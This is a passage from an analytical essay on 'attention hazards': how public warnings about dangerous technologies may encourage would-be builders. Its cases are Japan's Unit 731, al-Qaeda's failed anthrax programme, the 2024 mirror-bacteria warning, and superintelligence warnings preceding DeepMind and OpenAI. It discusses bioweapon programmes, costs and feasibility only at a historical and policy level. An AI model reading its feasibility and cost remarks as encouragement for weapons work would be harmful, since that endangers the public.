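Some of the speeches that led to the treaty gave more encouragement to people who wanted such weapons than the treaty itself did. In 1921 Lord Robert Cecil, one of the League's architects, told a committee of its Assembly that inventors had reportedly found ways to destroy whole civilian populations with poison bombs dropped from the air, and that he saw no reason to think they had reached the limit. He wanted scientists to publish their work on war gases because he thought countries would be less likely to use a weapon they all understood. Cecil was talking about gas, and nothing connects Ishii with the speech, but an officer asking his superiors to fund an unusual weapon could have quoted it almost unchanged.

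### Foreign programmes and the occupation of Manchuria

Other countries' programmes would have been better evidence of feasibility than a ban. Johnson notes that Germany had used biological sabotage in the First World War and that France ran a sophisticated research programme between the wars, both before Unit 731 existed. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* dates a formal Soviet programme to as early as 1925. Ishii spent two years visiting research facilities in Europe and America before setting up his own laboratory in Tokyo. It is unclear how much he learned there about secret military work. If he heard of it, it could have made him both more confident that the weapons were feasible and more afraid that Japan would fall behind.

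Whatever convinced Ishii did not quickly convince the army. He lobbied from the mid-1920s, but the high command was not interested enough to make him professor of immunology at its medical school in Tokyo until 1930. Harris attributes his rise to powerful patrons, including a war minister, and to the ultranationalist secret societies that were then gaining influence over the officer corps. Ishii belonged to several of these societies. He also wanted to raise the standing of army doctors, who would matter more in an army that used disease as a weapon.

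Ishii wanted to experiment on people, but Tokyo was too exposed. Japan's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 and 1932 then gave him prisoners, seclusion and the support of the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that occupied the region and faced the Soviet Union across the border. Tsuneishi describes Ishii's first unit there, which had about ten doctors and a hundred other staff, as a study of whether human experiments were feasible in Manchuria and would produce useful results. The army formally established Unit 731 in 1936, and by the end of 1939 Ishii's network had a staff of 10,045.

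The Protocol can't explain this timing. Its text was the same in 1926, when the army was not interested, and in 1936, when the emperor approved the new unit. Between those years, the army had become more radical, gained a territory where it could do as it liked, and moved up to the border of a country it expected to fight. At a Soviet trial in 1949, the Kwantung Army's last commander, Yamada Otozo, testified that the unit existed to prepare for germ warfare, chiefly against the Soviet Union. Defendants at such trials admitted whatever the prosecutors wanted, but his admission is consistent with where the army put its laboratories. At most, the treaty explains one man's enthusiasm. That enthusiasm mattered because he was the programme's chief organiser, but he needed much more before he could build anything.

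Ishii's weapons also worked much less well than he expected. His researchers had killed at least 850 people in experiments by July 1943, and specialists widely accept a figure of about 3,000 deaths at the main site by 1945. His units' attacks on Chinese towns killed more. Yet Tsuneishi counts even the 1940 attack on the city of Ningbo, which killed 106 people, as a military failure. In a 1942 campaign in Zhejiang province, the army's own germs caused more than 10,000 casualties among Japanese troops, and the general staff lost confidence in biological weapons.

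By then Ishii himself had admitted the difficulty, telling a superior in February 1941 that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". He had been promoting biological weapons for about fifteen years, and thousands of people died while he learned their limits. If other people's fear first persuaded him to promote the weapons, it also misled him about how well they worked.

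### Al-Zawahiri's message of 15 April 1999

The evidence about al-Qaeda is much better because it comes from the group's own files. After American-led forces attacked Afghanistan in late 2001, Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed that thieves had taken them from the office of Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. An American airstrike had killed Atif in November. Cullison described the files in his newspaper that December and in the *Atlantic Monthly* in 2004. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the files in their article for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy.

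Al-Zawahiri wrote the message to Atif after reading most of a book on the subject. He reported that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, that they were as destructive as nuclear weapons, and that defending against them was very difficult. He wrote that al-Qaeda "only became aware of them" because its enemy had pointed them out, repeatedly voicing concern that people could make them simply from materials that were easy to get.

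This is very close to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, since al-Zawahiri was reading published books and journals that anyone in al-Qaeda could have consulted years before. In the decision rule's terms, he had learned from the enemy that C, the cost, was low, and from the book that V was enormous. He was less sure of his own group's ability, and he advised Atif that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed.

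In May 1999 the two men started a programme code-named al-Zabadi, or "Yogurt", with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Even before adjusting for sixty years of inflation, this was less than the $6,000 that the American Uranium Committee received in 1939. Spending so little requires hardly any confidence of success. If success was worth the equivalent of $10 million to the group, to take an invented figure, spending $4,000 would make sense at any probability of success, p, above 0.0004, or one chance in 2,500. The budget is good evidence that al-Zawahiri was curious, but not that he expected to succeed.

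His remark about the enemy needs some care, because he was trying to interest a colleague, and the idea that America had advertised its own weakness probably appealed to both of them. The word "only" is hard to reconcile with what the group had already done. Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, writes that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, and that American officials believed its leader, Osama bin Laden, had invested in a nerve agent. The group's formal structure, which dated from the early 1990s, included a committee for weapons of mass destruction, and in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty.

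So al-Qaeda's leaders wanted a weapon of this kind before they read the warnings al-Zawahiri had in mind. The warnings seem to have suggested which one to try. The news that germ weapons were cheap and simple would have especially appealed to a group that had spent $1.5 million on uranium without getting a bomb.

### Cohen's bag of sugar and Aum Shinrikyo's attack

Al-Zawahiri did not say whose concerns he meant. He may have meant those of William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. On 16 November 1997 Cohen appeared on ABC television with a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the people there. Pita and Gunaratna suggest that this may have been one of the warnings, citing Milton Leitenberg, an American scholar of biological weapons. Leitenberg also reported an allegation that a photograph of Cohen holding the bag had turned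 up in Afghanistan.

Even if the photograph was there, it would not show that the broadcast came before the idea for the programme, because someone collecting material for a programme already under way would have kept it too. Al-Zawahiri's word "repeatedly" also implies a series of statements. Cohen's, made seventeen months before the message, was unusually vivid and may have been one of them, but the evidence does not establish more than that.

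In his 2007 memoir, *At the Center of the Storm*, former CIA director George Tenet instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to 1995, when Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. For a terrorist group, the attack was much stronger evidence of feasibility than a politician's demonstration with a bag of sugar, because it showed that an organisation without state backing could make and use such a weapon.

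However, al-Zawahiri is the better witness on germ weapons. Sarin is a chemical, and Tenet was explaining al-Qaeda's interest in unconventional weapons in general. Al-Zawahiri was explaining how the group came to notice the weapons described in the book he had been reading. He was also writing privately at the time about his own organisation, while Tenet was describing it from outside several years later.

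Both men may be right. The Tokyo attack presumably added to the alarm in Washington that al-Zawahiri noticed. If so, it influenced al-Qaeda's leaders both directly, through the news from Japan, and indirectly, through what American officials later said about terrorism. It would then be impossible to separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the attack that helped prompt them.

### Leitenberg's criticism of official warnings

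Leitenberg thought that American officials had exaggerated the threat of biological terrorism and so risked encouraging terrorists to try it. Al-Zawahiri's message supports him in one respect, because the claim that caught al-Zawahiri's attention, that the weapons were simple to make, was the least accurate part of the warnings. Cohen's demonstration was misleading in the same way, since it assumed that terrorists already had five pounds of anthrax, when obtaining that much would be most of the difficulty.

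Supporters of the warnings usually reply that preparedness needs public support. Vaccine stocks, disease monitoring and spare hospital beds cost money every year, but their benefits are hard to see until there is an emergency. Legislators are reluctant to pay for them unless voters believe in the danger, and showing a bag of sugar on television can explain that danger in seconds. Most of these measures also help against natural epidemics. Supporters can also point out that al-Qaeda did try to make a biological weapon. In 2005 an American government commission concluded that the programme had been more advanced than intelligence agencies first estimated.

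Officials would have found it hard to describe the harm without saying how easy the weapons were supposed to be. A voter who hears that only governments with large teams of experts can make a germ weapon has little reason to worry about terrorists, so the claim of ease was much of what made the warnings persuasive. Leitenberg's objection is strongest where the claim was false, because then officials were winning support with an error that also made the weapon more attractive to an attacker. A more accurate warning would have raised less alarm and probably less money, but it would also have given al-Zawahiri less reason to write to Atif about these weapons.

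Striking comparisons of this kind can be useful for a long time to people who want an attack. In February 2009, on the television channel al-Jazira, the Kuwaiti professor Abdallah al-Nafisi promoted an anthrax attack on the United States and claimed that four pounds of anthrax would kill 330,000 Americans within an hour. He may never have heard of Cohen's broadcast, but he used a small, familiar weight in the same way while trying to recruit attackers.

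### How al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo failed

Al-Zawahiri's plan depended on finding a specialist, but he never found a satisfactory one. He first used Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani state research council, who travelled to Europe in 1999. In letters later found near Kandahar, Rauf reported that he had obtained neither a dangerous strain of anthrax nor a vaccine, and complained about a lack of money. Al-Zawahiri was unhappy with Rauf's results and attitude, and dropped him in 2000.

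The next candidate was Yazid Sufaat, a former captain in the Malaysian army with a bachelor's degree from a Californian university. An Indonesian militant known as Hambali introduced him to al-Zawahiri as the "man who was capable of leading" the programme. Sufaat worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the American-led attack in October 2001 forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He then moved to Indonesia and asked a relative of Hambali's who worked in microbiology to help him start again. The relative refused, and Malaysian police arrested Sufaat that December.

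Scholars disagree about how close al-Qaeda came to having a biological weapon. Harmouch considers its efforts far more advanced than people remember. She writes that Rauf and Sufaat "obtained anthrax strains" and that only the invasion stopped them. She also quotes Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, who led the CIA's work on the subject, calling the group's wider weapons programme methodical and professional. Pita and Gunaratna, who interviewed members of the intelligence services that arrested and questioned the two men, describe a series of failed attempts to recruit scientists. They write that Rauf never got a dangerous strain, and they do not report that Sufaat did.

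Their account of what al-Qaeda had is more convincing, since it agrees with Rauf's own letters. Some of the disagreement may also come from wording, because a harmless strain used for vaccines is still an anthrax strain. Harmouch mentions that Sufaat briefed al-Qaeda's leaders on what he called successful anthrax work, but he had reason to overstate his success to the people funding him. Her point about the invasion is harder to answer, because the invasion came after Sufaat had been at work for less than a year, and nobody can know what he would have achieved in five.

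When Aum Shinrikyo tried to attack Tokyo with anthrax in the summer of 1993, it used a harmless strain of the kind found in vaccines. The cult had plenty of money and equipment, no army interrupted its work, and Japanese law gave religious bodies tax exemptions and some protection from official interference. Pita and Gunaratna add that even the American and Soviet programmes, with large teams of experts, had to give up some lines of research. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which a group cannot get from a book or a warning.

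The warnings that al-Zawahiri noticed therefore affected what al-Qaeda wanted much more than what it could do. They may even have wasted a little of its time, since the group worked for more than two years on a project that produced no weapon, and it carried out the attacks of September 2001 without one. The project's failure is a weak defence of the warnings, because the officials who gave them did not know that the group would fail, and a group can remain interested in a weapon after its first attempt fails.

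Harmouch finds that al-Qaeda figures were still urging their followers to acquire weapons of mass destruction in books published in 2022 and 2023. They now also give other reasons for doing so. Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, has written that nothing else will deter America and other powers. Al-Qaeda has also commented on how badly COVID-19 damaged the economies of major countries, which it could see without a warning from American officials.

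## The 2024 warning about mirror bacteria

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, which some of them had hoped for years to build. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) made the case in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, an article in *Science*, and in an accompanying 299-page technical report. Al-Zawahiri's 1999 message shows that such a warning can reach people who want a weapon. The scientists had considered this risk, and they explained why they published anyway.

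### Why the authors thought mirror bacteria dangerous

Many of the molecules in living cells could exist in two forms that mirror each other, as a left hand mirrors a right. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, and evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and a cell with only some of its molecules reversed would function badly.

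On its own, a mirror bacterium would grow much like an ordinary one, but other organisms might be unable to stop it. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules. James Smith, a co-author, told the careers advice group 80,000 Hours that a mirror bacterium would fit the body's receptors about as well as a left hand fits a right-handed glove. Viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it either. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that mirror bacteria would spread through many ecosystems and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people. They described their analysis as uncertain, and most of them had begun as sceptics.

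### How would-be builders came to issue the warning

In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest exciting, high-risk projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Ornes (2026) reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that mirror bacteria became a leading candidate. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalled John Glass, a pioneer of synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute. No immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended. Zadeh reports in *The Doomsday Organism* that a team of biologists then won grants of around $4 million to pursue the idea. Public funders in China and Germany also supported work on mirror biology.

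The danger had been described before 2024. After a team made the first mirror-image protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life if they escaped. *Wired* magazine made a similar point in 2010. Few scientists took much notice, because such an organism seemed such a remote prospect. The World Health Organization (WHO) says that nobody thoroughly assessed the risk until building one began to look possible.

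The thorough assessment began outside the field, with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. It had been compiling research on catastrophic biological risks, and in 2019 began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity, including mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt took his concerns to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman could not reassure him, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists Relman consulted. Through late 2023 and early 2024 the growing group asked experts to disprove the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, at first thought antibodies would deal with a mirror microbe as they deal with any other shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the earlier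 steps in how the body detects an invader.

By mid-2024, Glass and the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak were leading a formal working group. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues say the group included researchers whose long-term goal had been to create mirror bacteria, but they don't say how many. Adamala was one of these researchers. She had shared the 2019 grant, and Smith says a few of her coauthors had too.

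Their history made the warning more persuasive. By the earlier reasoning about likelihood ratios, an alarm from people who are giving up their own project is stronger evidence than one from people with nothing to lose. Their history also made the warning a stronger sign that mirror bacteria could be built, since these scientists were the best able to judge.

In the second half of 2024 the group briefed people who would have to respond. Relman spoke to White House officials, members of the defence community and the National Security Agency. Others met American research funders, the United Nations, the British and Singaporean governments and funding bodies from Brazil. They reached the Chinese government indirectly. "We were trying to not blindside anybody," Glass said. A few weeks before publication, he also told the security committee of an engineering biology consortium, under an embargo.

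### The authors' case for going public

The authors conceded in the technical report that releasing it would inevitably draw attention to a potentially destructive development, and that publicity is not always the best way to deal with a threat. They gave two main reasons for publishing it anyway.

The scientists who issued the warning expected well-meaning researchers to create mirror bacteria eventually if nobody objected. Smith finds this argument the most compelling. Without a warning, he thinks, researchers would either have built the organism or noticed the danger much later, with less time to respond. Funders would have had no reason to think the work was dangerous, and so no reason to refuse to support it on those grounds.

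The other reason was that the authors expected disclosure to deprive hostile groups of unwitting help from scientists, while telling them little they could use in the near term. The authors thought that creating mirror bacteria within a decade would take something like the Human Genome Project, with many skilled scientists and a large budget. A hostile group could not easily organise that, but it might one day use what others had developed in good faith.

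The decision rule set out earlier helps explain why the same warning could affect the two audiences so differently. Scientists who accept the warning must subtract the expected harm from V, the value of success. If the harm is large enough, V is negative, and a higher p, the chance of success, only strengthens the case for stopping. For someone who wants to kill as many people as possible, the harm makes V large. The protection against that person is C, the cost. Smith cites estimates that $500 million to $1 billion would be enough to make mirror life from the present state of knowledge. The lower figure is 125,000 times the $4,000 upper limit of al-Qaeda's budget for its biological programme.

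Adamala and colleagues judged the ability to make mirror bacteria to be at least a decade away. Smith reports that most synthetic biologists in the field say 10 to 30 years, though he thinks these estimates leave out how much advanced AI might speed up the work. George Church of Harvard, who coauthored the paper with Adamala, expects it much sooner. Adamala and colleagues wanted to begin the discussion while the technical barriers were still high. Smith adds that scientists can resume research after an unnecessary pause but cannot take back published knowledge.

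The group could have kept warning people privately. It had done so for more than two years and had already persuaded several of the scientists most likely to build the organism. Publication therefore mattered more for laboratories the group had not reached and for students who had not yet chosen a subject. A private agreement among a few dozen people could not have bound those laboratories or students, and it would have been hard to turn into rules. It might also have leaked, and the secrecy would then have drawn attention to the idea.

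### The case against publicity

The main risk was an attention hazard more than an idea hazard, because both the organism and its danger had already appeared in print. After December 2024, someone looking for a way to cause mass death could learn that 38 eminent scientists, including two Nobel laureates, took this one very seriously. Smith calls it the worst biological threat he has seen described, and Esvelt has said openly that someone could turn the results into a weapon.

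The technical report also brought together scattered work. Glass told Ornes that chemists and synthetic biologists had known little of each other's progress, so specialists on either side could underestimate how close mirror life was. Smith had not believed that anyone could realistically make it in ten years. When he learned of the recent advances, he thought the field was "way further along than I would have guessed". The authors needed this assessment to persuade funders that the problem was real, but it could also raise a hostile reader's estimate of p.

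Some of the authors' later remarks were more encouraging than the article to a reader who wanted to make mirror bacteria. According to Zadeh, Church told Harvard Magazine that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already start from published work. The remark may help convey urgency, but it undercuts the assurance that only a huge and well-funded effort could succeed.

The strongest objection to publishing the warning is that it will still be in print when the work is cheaper. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board noted that progress on mirror molecules could lower the cost of making a mirror microbe. The authors argued that malicious readers could do little with the information soon. They also said scientists could keep the barriers high by not developing certain components and by monitoring sales of some materials. Whether publication was wise therefore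 depends partly on whether governments and funders adopt and keep such limits. If they don't, the warning will have drawn attention to a weapon that became easier to build.

States present a different problem. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) suggest that an actor might build mirror life because it rejects the scientific concerns, thinks it can control the risks or expects to gain a weapon it can control. They think secrecy is infeasible and destabilising. They advise the United States to avoid statements that could spur competition, and to commit to not developing mirror life even if it suspects that others are doing so.

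The last recommendation addresses the fear effect, which should be weak here. Frisch and Peierls could argue that a British bomb would deter a German one. But a country's own mirror bacteria would not protect it from a rival's, since either could spread everywhere. Building them would therefore not avert L, the loss from being beaten. A government might still want mirror bacteria for research on defences, but Adamala and colleagues say that none of the defensive research they propose requires them. The fear effect could return if officials came to believe that a rival had found a way to control the organism.

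### The response in 2025 and 2026

The public paid less attention than some of the scientists expected. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago who had heard Glass's embargoed briefing, told Zadeh she was shocked "when it didn't stop the world". In October 2025, at a large synthetic biology fair in Paris, Zadeh watched a panel chair poll the audience of a session on mirror life. Most had never heard the term or had heard it only briefly. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), also written for RAND, found that awareness was still limited outside specialist circles.

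Scientific bodies and funders responded much more. In February 2025, at a meeting marking fifty years since the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering, nearly 100 people signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life if the risks are as bad as they seem. A German expert committee endorsed the analysis of the risks, and British officials wrote that the creation of mirror life should be prevented. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders announced that they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe.

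Several of the authors also helped set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which Smith directs, to support further discussion. Coefficient Giving and the Sloan Foundation are among its funders. One meeting it supported drew more than 125 people, according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025). The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025, and the University of Manchester hosted a conference the same month on where to draw limits. Other researchers have begun to prepare in case prevention fails. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports work that may make it possible to detect mirror organisms.

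Most of these responses are recommendations or promises. Parker and colleagues write that governments have not yet set out policies on mirror life, so the British statement was apparently an opinion rather than a rule. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, told Zadeh that a halt needs "something with teeth". She thinks funders and academic publishers could enforce one because scientists depend on them, though this would stop only legitimate work. She recalled that when American officials lifted a pause on risky virus experiments in 2017, a number of papers appeared at once, as if the research had continued in the background.

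### Disagreement about the risk and the limits

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, doubts that mirror organisms will exist soon or do much harm if they do. He argues that they would face fierce competition from natural microbes and could not use the same food. The scientists who issued the warning reply that some nutrients are identical to their mirror images, and that enough of these are available for mirror bacteria to grow. Other critics point out that some sugars on natural microbes already come in both mirror forms and that the immune system recognises both. Alexander Titus, a member of a US commission on biotechnology, worries that a doomsday scenario distracts from measurable threats and may become a case of "the boy who cried wolf".

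Esvelt says that nobody has seriously challenged the central hypothesis. This gives it only limited support, because the most direct test would require the organism itself. Researchers can study how immune systems react to mirror molecules, but Smith doubts that a few such experiments could rule out the danger from a whole class of bacteria. If the sceptics are right, the authors have exaggerated the harm and, like the officials whom Leitenberg criticised, made a weapon look more attractive than it is. However, an attacker who believed them would waste a great deal of money on an organism less harmful than expected.

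Scientists disagree more sharply about what else to restrict. Adamala and colleagues recommended limits on some precursors but no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which may make longer-lasting drugs. Much of the argument since then has been about the mirror ribosome, a mirror image of the structure that makes proteins in cells. Adamala considers it a natural place to stop. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China has spent a decade working towards one because it could help produce medicines. He says mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and warns against hasty bans. Glass thinks a mirror ribosome would shorten the estimate of 10 to 30 years.

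The warning seems to have won agreement largely because mirror bacteria offered only modest benefits. Adamala and colleagues concluded that scientists could make useful mirror molecules by other means, so by giving up the bacteria they would mainly lose an exciting project. Nearly everyone who had wanted to build the organism could accept that. The same people have given the same warning about the mirror ribosome, which might have commercial value, but scientists have not reached agreement on it.

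### Has the warning attracted anyone?

Ornes, Zadeh and Smith all describe the aftermath of the warning at length, and none mentions anyone who started working on mirror bacteria because of it. In July 2026 BBC Science Focus reported that no research groups were known to be working on mirror organisms. Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have said they aim to build a viable mirror cell, but they may be referring to statements made before the warning, such as one in a 2023 paper by the Australian chemist Richard Payne and his colleagues, who called mirror-image life one of the ultimate applications of mirror proteins.

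This is encouraging evidence about academic research, where people publish their aims and apply openly for money. It is very little evidence about malicious actors who might want mirror bacteria in the long term, the readers who worry Smith most. They would have no reason to announce their interest, and for now they could do almost nothing about it. Al-Zawahiri's message came to light only by chance, more than two and a half years after he wrote it. The mirror-bacteria warning is less than two years old, so any similar interest in it might not have surfaced yet.

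## The idea of superintelligence and the founding of DeepMind and OpenAI

Several of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had hoped to make them, but dropped the plan once they understood the danger. In AI, however, some of the people who took warnings about superintelligence most seriously later founded companies to build it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others have concluded that the people who warned about superintelligence also persuaded founders and investors that it was achievable and very valuable, and introduced some of them to each other.

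Writers on the subject had long presented the promise and the danger together. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that could design better machines than people could. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes him as calling it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. An ambitious reader might overlook this condition, which a cautious reader would dwell on.

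### AGI as a research aim around 2010

In 2010 an AI researcher who talked openly about building a machine as capable as a person risked looking like a crank. Researchers had promised such machines several times since the 1950s, and disappointed funders had cut research budgets. By 2010 most of the field worked on narrower problems, such as recognising speech.

Shane Legg, a computer scientist from New Zealand, helped to popularise the term AGI. In 2011 he gave human-level machine intelligence a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. He told Time that many people found such talk "completely bonkers". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two leading neural network researchers, thought his prediction was crazy and changed their minds only in 2023.

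Legg had first made the forecast about a decade earlier, while working as a software engineer, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Kurzweil expected growing computer power to produce superhuman intelligence, and welcomed it. Legg's belief that AGI was feasible therefore came from an enthusiast's book rather than a warning. He took the forecast seriously enough to start a doctorate in 2003, and called his thesis "Machine Super Intelligence". In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis, a former video-game designer, at University College London. They founded DeepMind in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis, to build AGI.

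Those who wrote about the danger of AGI were equally marginal, and some had also set out to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with the stated purpose to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute only later turned to reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. So few people thought AGI likely within their lifetimes that those who wanted it and those who feared it read the same books and went to the same conferences.

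### The Singularity Summit and DeepMind's first investors

The main conference was the Singularity Summit, which Yudkowsky's institute ran. Legg took Hassabis there when the two were looking for money, according to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and one of the main funders of early work on AI risk.

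Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess. At a party at Thiel's house, he remarked that the best players understood the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which count as equal in value. Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider's account of a *New York Times* report.

Yudkowsky contributed a personal contact. Legg already believed that AGI was feasible, and Hassabis was already running a company to build it. Hassabis might have reached Thiel some other way, since he said he had prepared for the meeting for a year. But a founder spends a year preparing for one investor mainly when there are few others to try, and Yudkowsky's institute had brought Thiel into the same small circle as Legg and Hassabis.

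It is less clear that Thiel invested because he feared superintelligence, or even had much confidence in it. LessWrong's *Book review* of the same history says he was comfortable backing DeepMind partly because it was such a contrarian bet. By late 2012 he had stopped backing it because he found the company too expensive and AI too mainstream. A first investment of $2.25 million also required very little belief. Even with a one in 10,000 chance of success, it would be worth making if success returned more than $22.5 billion, which an investor who had read about superintelligence could easily imagine. The sum suggests interest more than confidence, as does al-Qaeda's tiny budget for germ weapons.

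Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was another of the main early funders of work on AI risk. He invested in DeepMind's later rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. Thiel and Tallinn thus funded both warnings about superintelligence and one of the first companies that tried to build it.

### Elon Musk and the sale to Google

In 2012 Hassabis himself gave the warning that brought DeepMind another investor. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, told him during a tour of his rocket factory that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats, because machines could surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Isaacson (2023) writes in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, that Musk said nothing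 for almost a minute. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way of monitoring it.

This is the most direct case of a warning about superintelligence leading to investment in AGI. The warning worked partly because it came from the head of an AI company. When he said that machines might dispose of humanity, he also implied that his own work might lead there, which a philosopher making the same prediction would not have done. Musk presumably came away thinking such machines were more feasible, as well as newly afraid of them. His investment let him watch the company, but it also helped the company to continue.

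A few weeks later Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, the co-founder of Google and an old friend. His boasting about the investment may have helped prompt Google to buy the company, though Google had other reasons too. When Musk heard about the planned purchase at the end of 2013, he and a friend tried to raise money to stop it. They called Hassabis, and Musk told him that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

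Hassabis chose Google anyway, mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Facebook had offered more money, but he turned it down after deciding that its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, did not see why AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing.

By then Musk had spent many evenings trying to frighten Page, without success. Page thought that machines surpassing people would be the next stage of evolution, and he called Musk a "speciesist", someone biased in favour of his own species. Page did not count the end of human dominance as a harm, so Musk's warning did not reduce the value of success (V in the decision rule).

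### Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and its readers

In 2014, three years after he defined the idea hazard, Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. He argued that a machine much more intelligent than people would probably be very hard to control, and that its makers might get only one attempt at controlling it. To make the danger credible, he first had to argue that such a machine was possible. He described several routes to it, including AI software and the detailed simulation of a human brain, and cited surveys in which the typical expert gave even odds that human-level machines would exist by about 2040.

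Bostrom also argued that the first project to succeed might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. He meant this as a reason for care and cooperation. But it also makes the prize look enormous and losing to a rival look catastrophic, so a reader who accepted it would raise their estimates of both V and L, the loss from being beaten.

The book had influential readers in technology. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. That October he said at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Altman, who then ran Y Combinator (YC), which invests in new companies, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He called Bostrom's book the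 best thing he had seen on the subject.

Neither Musk nor Altman seems to have learned from Bostrom's book that AGI was possible. Hassabis had told Musk two years earlier, and Altman's praise suggests that he had already read other work on the subject. Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher, more likely gave them a fuller and more respectable account of the stakes. Musk's warnings then spread the idea to millions of people who would never read an academic book. Those warnings were an attention hazard in principle, but it is hard to name anyone who started building AGI because of them, apart from Musk and the people he recruited.

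Musk also tried to get the government to act. He met President Barack Obama alone in May 2015, explained the risk and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," Musk said, but he could tell that the president would not do anything.

### The emails of 2015

On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked what Musk thought of YC starting "a Manhattan Project for AI". The email became public because Musk later sued Altman and OpenAI, and Tech Emails, a site that publishes court exhibits, has reproduced it.

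This message is an almost pure example of the fear effect. Altman took it for granted that AGI was feasible, assumed that a rival was ahead, and concluded that he should build it too. The comparison with the Manhattan Project was apt, since many scientists had joined that project because they feared a German bomb.

Altman's plan of 24 June was more ambitious. The new lab would "create the first general AI", use it to give power to individuals, and treat safety as a "first-class requirement". He and Musk had also been discussing a public letter warning about AI and calling for regulation. Altman proposed waiting to release it until the lab was under way, and offered to leave Musk's name off. Musk replied "Agree on all" (Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

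The founders announced OpenAI as a non-profit on 11 December 2015. Musk had told co-founder Greg Brockman that $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside the budgets of Google and Facebook, and that they should announce $1 billion. According to Euronews (2026), Musk promised to cover "whatever anyone else doesn't provide". He eventually gave at least $38 million.

Musk still feared DeepMind after OpenAI's launch. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Anyone who follows that rule when deciding whether to join a race deliberately sets q, the believed chance that a rival will succeed first, too high, though the rule may be sensible in business. Musk did overestimate DeepMind, which had no AGI by 2019. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's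 board, he put the chance of OpenAI being relevant at zero and wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis".

### Musk's testimony and other founders' motives

When the lawsuit came to trial in 2026, Musk gave a simpler explanation. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist'," he told the court, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* (Reuters, 2026) reports that he said he had asked himself what the opposite of Google would be, and decided on an open-source non-profit.

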